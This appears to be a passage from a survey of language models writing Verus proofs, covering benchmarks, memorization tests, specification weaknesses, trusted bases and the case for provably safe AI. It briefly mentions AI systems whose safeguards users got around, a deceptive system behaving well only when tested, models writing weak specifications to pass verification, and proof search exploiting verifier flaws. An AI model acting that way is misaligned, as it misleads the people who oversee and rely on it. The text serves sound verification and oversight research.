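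The problem is worse in smaller samples. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, used only 26 tasks from Verus-Bench. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a counterexample before each repair, and rewarded it when Verus accepted the result and when it stated invariants in order of dependency. It solved 23 of the 26 tasks in one run of up to ten rounds. Sonnet 4.5 solved 19, GPT-4o 11 and the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash 6. The 95 percent confidence interval for 23 of 26 is about 71 to 96 percent, so the lead over Sonnet 4.5 could easily be due to chance. The model had probably also trained on other tasks from the same collection, since Sun and colleagues describe Verus-Bench as "in-distribution".

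### Tests for memorization

To test whether models were reproducing memorized solutions from the published benchmark, Jun Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tasks. It renamed variables, added code that has no effect, or replaced simple instructions with longer equivalents. This produced 266 tasks that Verus could still verify.

If the scores depended on memory, they should fall on disguised tasks. With ExVerus, Sonnet 4.5 went from 88.4 percent on the original tasks to 90.6 percent on the disguised ones, and o4-mini went from 74.7 to 79.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder improved too. Only GPT-4o got worse, falling from 51.4 to 41.0 percent. It still solved 50.0 percent of the renamed tasks but did worst on programs with more complicated control flow, where it solved under 30 percent. This suggests the drop came from trouble following the code rather than from losing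 memorized answers.

This is decent evidence against simple copying, but the two sets of tasks are not equally hard. The disguised set includes only tasks for which a language model had produced a working proof, which may have removed some difficult ones. A model could also remember the right invariant for a familiar algorithm and reuse it with new variable names.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* offers a cleaner test of whether models do better on code in their training data, though its tasks are different. It includes 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose developers supplied the code before its public release. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83 percent of these and 81 percent of the whole collection. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from November 2025, proved 93 and 94 percent. Neither model did noticeably worse on the Atmosphere tasks, whose code could not have been in its training data.

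### Proofs from real systems

The 849 tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* come from eight verified projects, including operating systems, storage software and a memory allocator. Each task asks for the proof of one function or lemma, and a single file contains all the definitions it depends on. The tasks differ from those in Verus-Bench in more than length:

| Average per task | Verus-Bench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
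|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Of these, loop invariants | 7 | 1 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Loop invariants make up most of the proofs in Verus-Bench and almost none of those in real systems. A model can therefore improve on Verus-Bench and get worse on VeruSAGE-Bench, or the reverse. In the VeruSyn study, training on the agent logs lowered the model's Verus-Bench score from 57 to 18 percent with one attempt per task, but raised its score on 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks from 15 to 39 percent with 100 attempts. The model trained by Sun and colleagues did better than Sonnet 4.5 on their Verus-Bench sample but solved 16 of 53 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 40.

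The software around the model has just as large an effect here. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 31 percent of the Atmosphere tasks in 600 attempts when it was given the error messages but no agent. It solved 83 percent as a coding agent that could read files, edit the proof and run Verus at any point.

### Why hand-built agents helped only some models

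The VeruSAGE-Bench team compared two kinds of agent. One was a general coding agent with a short prompt, access to Verus and its standard library, and a tool that detects cheating. The other extended AutoVerus with a planner and more than 16 specialised agents, and stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

| Model | General agent | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% (3.3 min, $0.8) | 41% (12.8 min, $0.7) |
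| GPT-5 | 50% (3.7 min, $1.3) | 56% (12.7 min, $0.5) |
| Sonnet 4 | 64% (9.2 min, $6.7) | 58% (7.1 min, $1.7) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 81% (7.2 min, $5.6) | 67% (6.9 min, $1.5) |
| Opus 4.5 | 94% (15.3 min, $13.7) | not run |

The times and costs are averages per task. The original AutoVerus with o4-mini solved 20 percent.

With the general agent, weaker models stopped too early. On the hardest project, Anvil Controller, o4-mini ran Verus 2.6 times per task and stopped within three minutes, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it 13.6 times. The hand-built agent kept o4-mini working and directed its next steps. Sonnet 4.5 kept working without that help, and the fixed steps limited how much it could explore the code and revise its approach. Running it with the general agent cost almost four times as much and took about the same time, presumably because it read and wrote much more. The comparison therefore does not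 show which design is better for an equal budget. To save money, the team did not run Opus 4.5 with the hand-built agent.

### What the human lemmas contribute

These results depend on help from the original developers, whose proofs used lemmas in 460 of the tasks. The standard version of each task removes the lemmas' proofs but keeps their statements, and lets the model use them without proving them. This reveals much of the proof's plan, because the model can see how an expert divided up the problem.

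When the team removed the lemmas as well, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell only from 92 to 87 percent, but the average cost rose to $52 per task. Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71 to 57 percent. On Anvil Controller, which manages computers in a cluster, Opus 4.5 proved 41 percent of the tasks at an average of $96 each, and Sonnet 4.5 proved 19 percent. Opus 4.5's attempt at one Anvil task cost more than $500 and ended without a proof.

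Many Anvil proofs require a stronger statement than the one the developer wants to prove, much as proving *j* ≤ 200 required *j* = 2*i* in the earlier Houdini example. In Anvil, the additional facts concern the state of a whole distributed system. *VeruSAGE-Bench* identifies finding them as a main weakness of both models. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

The success rates also do not show how the models reached their proofs. Sonnet 4.5 got only 3 percent of its proofs right at the first attempt. Its successful proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for people. In one Atmosphere proof, it wrote 16 lines of case analysis that Verus did not need, because a library lemma on the previous line was enough. The models often guess which facts might help and use Verus to check whether they do. Accepted proofs found this way are no less valid, but people have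 to read and maintain the extra lines, and guessing may work less well on long proofs.

In a complete project, a system must also find the relevant code, which the single-file tasks do not require. RagVerus, an earlier system that combined AutoVerus and GPT-4o with a search for related code and proofs, worked inside complete projects and solved fewer than 20 percent of its tasks.

### When the model also writes the code

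In all these tests, the program already exists. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the model only a specification, from which it must write both the program and its proof. This is more work, but the model may choose any program that meets the specification, including one that it finds easy to prove, whereas in Verus-Bench it may not even move an assignment out of a loop to make the proof easier. The two benchmarks' scores therefore differ in more than difficulty. A weak specification also does more damage in vericoding, because no existing program limits what the model can write.

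## What a verified program guarantees, and what that means for provable safety

When Verus accepts a function *f* with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, it has established that the result meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. Formally, *P*(*x*) implies *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) for every *x*. This guarantee holds only if the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything the guarantee depends on that nobody has proved.

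Getting from "Verus accepts it" to "the program does what we want" takes four premises:

- The specification captures what people want.
- Verus, Z3 and the Rust compiler contain no error that lets a false claim through.
- The code that runs is the code that Verus checked.
- The hardware, the operating system and the rest of the software behave as the proof assumes.

A model that solved every task in Verus-Bench would not make any of these more likely to be true.

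### Does the specification capture the intent?

Chen and colleagues, who built the SAFE training method, illustrate Verus with a binary search, which finds the position of a number *k* in a sorted list. The precondition is that the list is in ascending order and contains *k*. The postcondition is that the result *r* is at least 0 and less than the length of the list, and that the element at position *r* is *k*.

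If the postcondition had only the first part, `0 <= r`, Verus would accept the program, but the proof would be nearly useless. The result's integer type already excludes negative numbers, so a function that always returned 7 would also pass.

Even the full specification leaves gaps. If *k* occurs several times, the function may return any of its positions, even if the caller needs the first. The guarantee also holds only when the call meets the precondition. If someone searches for 4 in the list [1, 3, 5], the program returns position 2, where the element is 5. Verus would reject this call in verified code, but ordinary Rust code can make it without any warning because Verus erases the precondition before compilation.

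Language models wrote the 19,017 specifications that SAFE used, so Chen and colleagues needed to score them automatically. They started with test cases that each pair an input with its correct output. A specification's *correctness* is the share of these cases it accepts. They then replaced each output with a different random value, and *completeness* is the share of these altered cases that the specification rejects.

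For example, searching the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] for each number in turn should return 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the altered outputs are 3, 7, 0, 9 and 2.

| Postcondition | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| *r* ≥ 0 | 5/5 = 100% | 0/5 = 0% |
| 0 ≤ *r* < length | 5/5 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0 ≤ *r* < length, and element *r* is *k* | 5/5 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |
| 0 < *r* < length, and element *r* is *k* | 4/5 = 80% | 5/5 = 100% |

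SAFE kept specifications that scored at least 80 percent for correctness and 60 percent for completeness. It would drop the first two specifications here and keep the others, although the last is wrong because it forbids the right answer whenever *k* comes first in the list. The team set the correctness threshold below 100 percent because GPT had written some of the test cases, which could be wrong. They tolerated incomplete specifications because complete ones would have been too hard for the early models to prove.

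That makes sense for training data but not for software that people rely on. Even a perfect score covers only the cases someone tried, so these measures have the weakness of testing that verification was meant to remove.

Verus-Bench does not test whether models can write specifications, because people wrote or reviewed its specifications before giving them to models. Models seem to be less reliable at writing specifications than at writing proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarises several studies of this problem. In one, specifications that language models wrote for Verus omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures. In another, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into the proof language Lean. Of its statements, 89.5 percent compiled, but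 only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, but one of their examples is easy to check by hand. A translation tool received the false step "3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45) and declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim becomes provable. The same thing can happen in Verus, which will accept any postcondition if no input can meet a function's precondition.

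Experts can get specifications wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examines the company Cryspen's verified implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption method. It reports that, from its first version in August 2024, the formal specification computed a different function from the official standard, FIPS 203. It also reports that the checker was set to accept the proof linking the code to the specification without checking it, so nothing exposed the mismatch. The two companies are in dispute, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

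A specification can be easier to review than the program it describes. For binary search, a reviewer reads three short conditions instead of a loop that is easy to get wrong. This advantage is less clear for the large systems in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, where a single task can depend on hundreds of lines of specification.

### Can the checker be trusted?

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. He describes the checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified. This description fits some proof assistants better than it fits Verus. Both Verus and Z3 are large programs, and an error in either could let a false claim through.

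Most errors by Verus and Z3 are harmless, because Z3 usually fails by not finding a proof that exists. Accepting an incorrect proof is rarer, but automated proof search makes this kind of error more dangerous. A system that makes hundreds of attempts and keeps whatever passes will also keep a proof that exploits a flaw in the verifier, such as the loophole involving endless loops that Verus has since closed.

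The trusted base also includes descriptions of library functions. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, built a verified data structure that needed to divide a number by 64 and round up. Rust's `div_ceil` does this, but Verus's library had no formal description of it. A programmer can supply one, but Verus then assumes it is correct without checking it. Crichton wrote out the calculation instead. The obvious formula, (*d* + 63) / 64, overflows for very large *d*, which Verus does not allow, so he used a slightly longer one.

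Proof assistants with smaller checkers still depend on other software. In *Who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs. This exposed a buffer overflow that a correct proof about the zlib code could not have prevented, because the bug was in the Lean runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run.

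### Is the verified code the code that runs?

Some verification tools check a model of a system instead of the system itself. Crichton gives the example of TLA+, which can check the design of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. TLA+ can't check whether a Rust program implements that design correctly.

Language models can make this gap worse. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. In the same benchmark, models from leading AI companies scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but around 46 percent for matching the real code.

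Verus avoids this problem by checking the Rust source directly. But computers run machine code, and a compiler error could make it behave differently from the source. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete compiled Linux program. A proof about the machine code doesn't require trusting the compiler, but it does need an accurate model of the x86 instruction set, which Leip calls notably harder to describe than simpler designs such as RISC-V.

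Assumptions about the hardware remain in either case. For example, Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared servers. According to NW Quantum's *Isabelle/HOL*, the engine's proof depends partly on a specification of the Graviton5 processor. If a chip doesn't match that specification, the proof may not apply.

Verified software is still no worse than ordinary software, which depends on the same compilers and chips. Verification removes one large source of error, and the remaining errors are in places that people can list and inspect.

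### The argument for provably safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to use such proofs to control AI systems that people cannot otherwise trust. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore demand a proof of safety from an AI and check it, whatever the AI's motives. The paper also proposes hardware that runs only software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.

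They divide the work into discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023, they thought the two hard steps were writing the code and writing the proof.

Verus-Bench measures only the proof step. Both this paper and the one by Dalrymple and colleagues discussed below appeared before the benchmark, so applying its results to their arguments is an inference. Still, the results support the claim that AI can take over much of the proof writing. That would save a lot of labour, since the case studies by Lattuada and colleagues needed 31,000 lines of proof for 6,100 lines of code. *VeruSAGE-Bench* reports that language models have since completed 33 proofs that an operating system's human developers had not yet finished.

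*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

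They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

A Verus proof has the same basic structure, but its world model is little more than the rules of Rust. In the binary search, the only effect that matters is the number the function returns. A proof about an AI system that acts in the physical world needs a far larger world model.

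### The case against, and the replies

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that refuse to operate without a proof of safety. Such a proof would need a definition of which sequences are dangerous, and that depends on what the sequences do in a human body and how people use them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that proving a real AI system safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who notes that a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. He also suspects that any design simple enough to prove safe would need an infeasible amount of computing power. A more immediate worry is that a world model will omit things that physicists already understand. A capable system searching for ways to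 reach its goal may well find the actions whose effects the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer partial answers. To be cautious, developers can build a world model that includes more outcomes than could really occur. They can also combine several safety specifications, define harm for one setting at a time, or settle for a limit on the probability of harm. Each approach has a drawback. A very cautious model may rule out useful actions, and a narrow definition of harm may not cover the actual danger. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could provably reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but this would not show that the sequences it accepts are harmless.

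Neural networks pose a separate problem. Unlike a sorting function, which has a known job and code that shows how it does it, a language model gets its behaviour from billions of numbers set by training, and there is no agreed formal definition of a good answer to an arbitrary question. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect powerful deployed systems to be mostly conventional programs instead. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and write the proofs, or other AI tools would extract verifiable code from the networks.

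This would solve the problem only for abilities that still work once converted to ordinary code. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of what people want from AI can be written as programs with clear specifications. Verus-Bench can't be used to answer that, because all its tasks are already such programs.

The argument is strongest for the software around an AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computer security, where they consider it quite easy to specify, without a theory of harm, that nobody can gain access without valid credentials. But proving that a lock opens only for the right code gives little protection if the code is easy to guess. In one of their own examples, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

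*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covers Cobblestone, a later system that builds guaranteed proofs from a language model's unreliable attempts. An average run took 14.7 minutes and cost $1.25. Cobblestone supports the hope that people can use proofs from models they do not trust, but it does not help them decide what to prove.

### Proofs of existing software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which look for crashes, into specifications, and Claude proved that no permitted input could cause a failure. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

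*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. That is too much to review by hand, but no one needs to, because the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

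The project avoided much of the specification problem by choosing a property that makes sense for almost any library. A program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This rules out many security holes, but a library that returns wrong answers without crashing would still pass. The team also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

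EconoTimes lists further limits. The guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points in the libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The proofs apply only to the compiled RISC-V code. Many computers that use these libraries have x86 processors, which run different machine code.

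Anthropic's project also used Verus, on a generated Rust interpreter for part of the Python language. Amazon used Verus for only part of its verification of the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to the company's announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, engineers used Verus and another tool, Iris, for the parts that coordinate simultaneous operations, such as locks, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify what the engine's functions do. The proofs cover confidentiality and integrity, including that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. Ali Saidi, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, calls this "only the starting point". The company plans to extend verification to all major components that affect security and to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

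Interest is spreading to other industries where software failures have serious consequences. Barker (2026) reports in *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* that AdaCore, which has three decades of experience with high-integrity software, will work on Verus with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

GitHub Next and Microsoft Research are trying to bring Verus to everyday programming. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which people review what the software should do and Verus checks the code. A team states a rule in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens." An AI agent asks about unclear cases and records the answers in a document that two reviewers must approve. The tool turns what it can into a Verus specification, and an agent must produce code that provably meets it. Tests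 cover what proofs cannot, such as an outside cryptography library. If the specification contradicts itself, the question goes back to the team.

Lavaee and colleagues designed this process to prevent what they call "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own weak specification and then proves that the code meets it. The questions are useful because even the rule about admin tokens is incomplete, since a program that never issues a token satisfies it. But the tool doesn't require users to know formal methods, so they may be unable to tell whether the Verus specification matches the plain-language document they approved. The tool has a language model look for gaps, which helps only as far as that model can recognise a bad specification.
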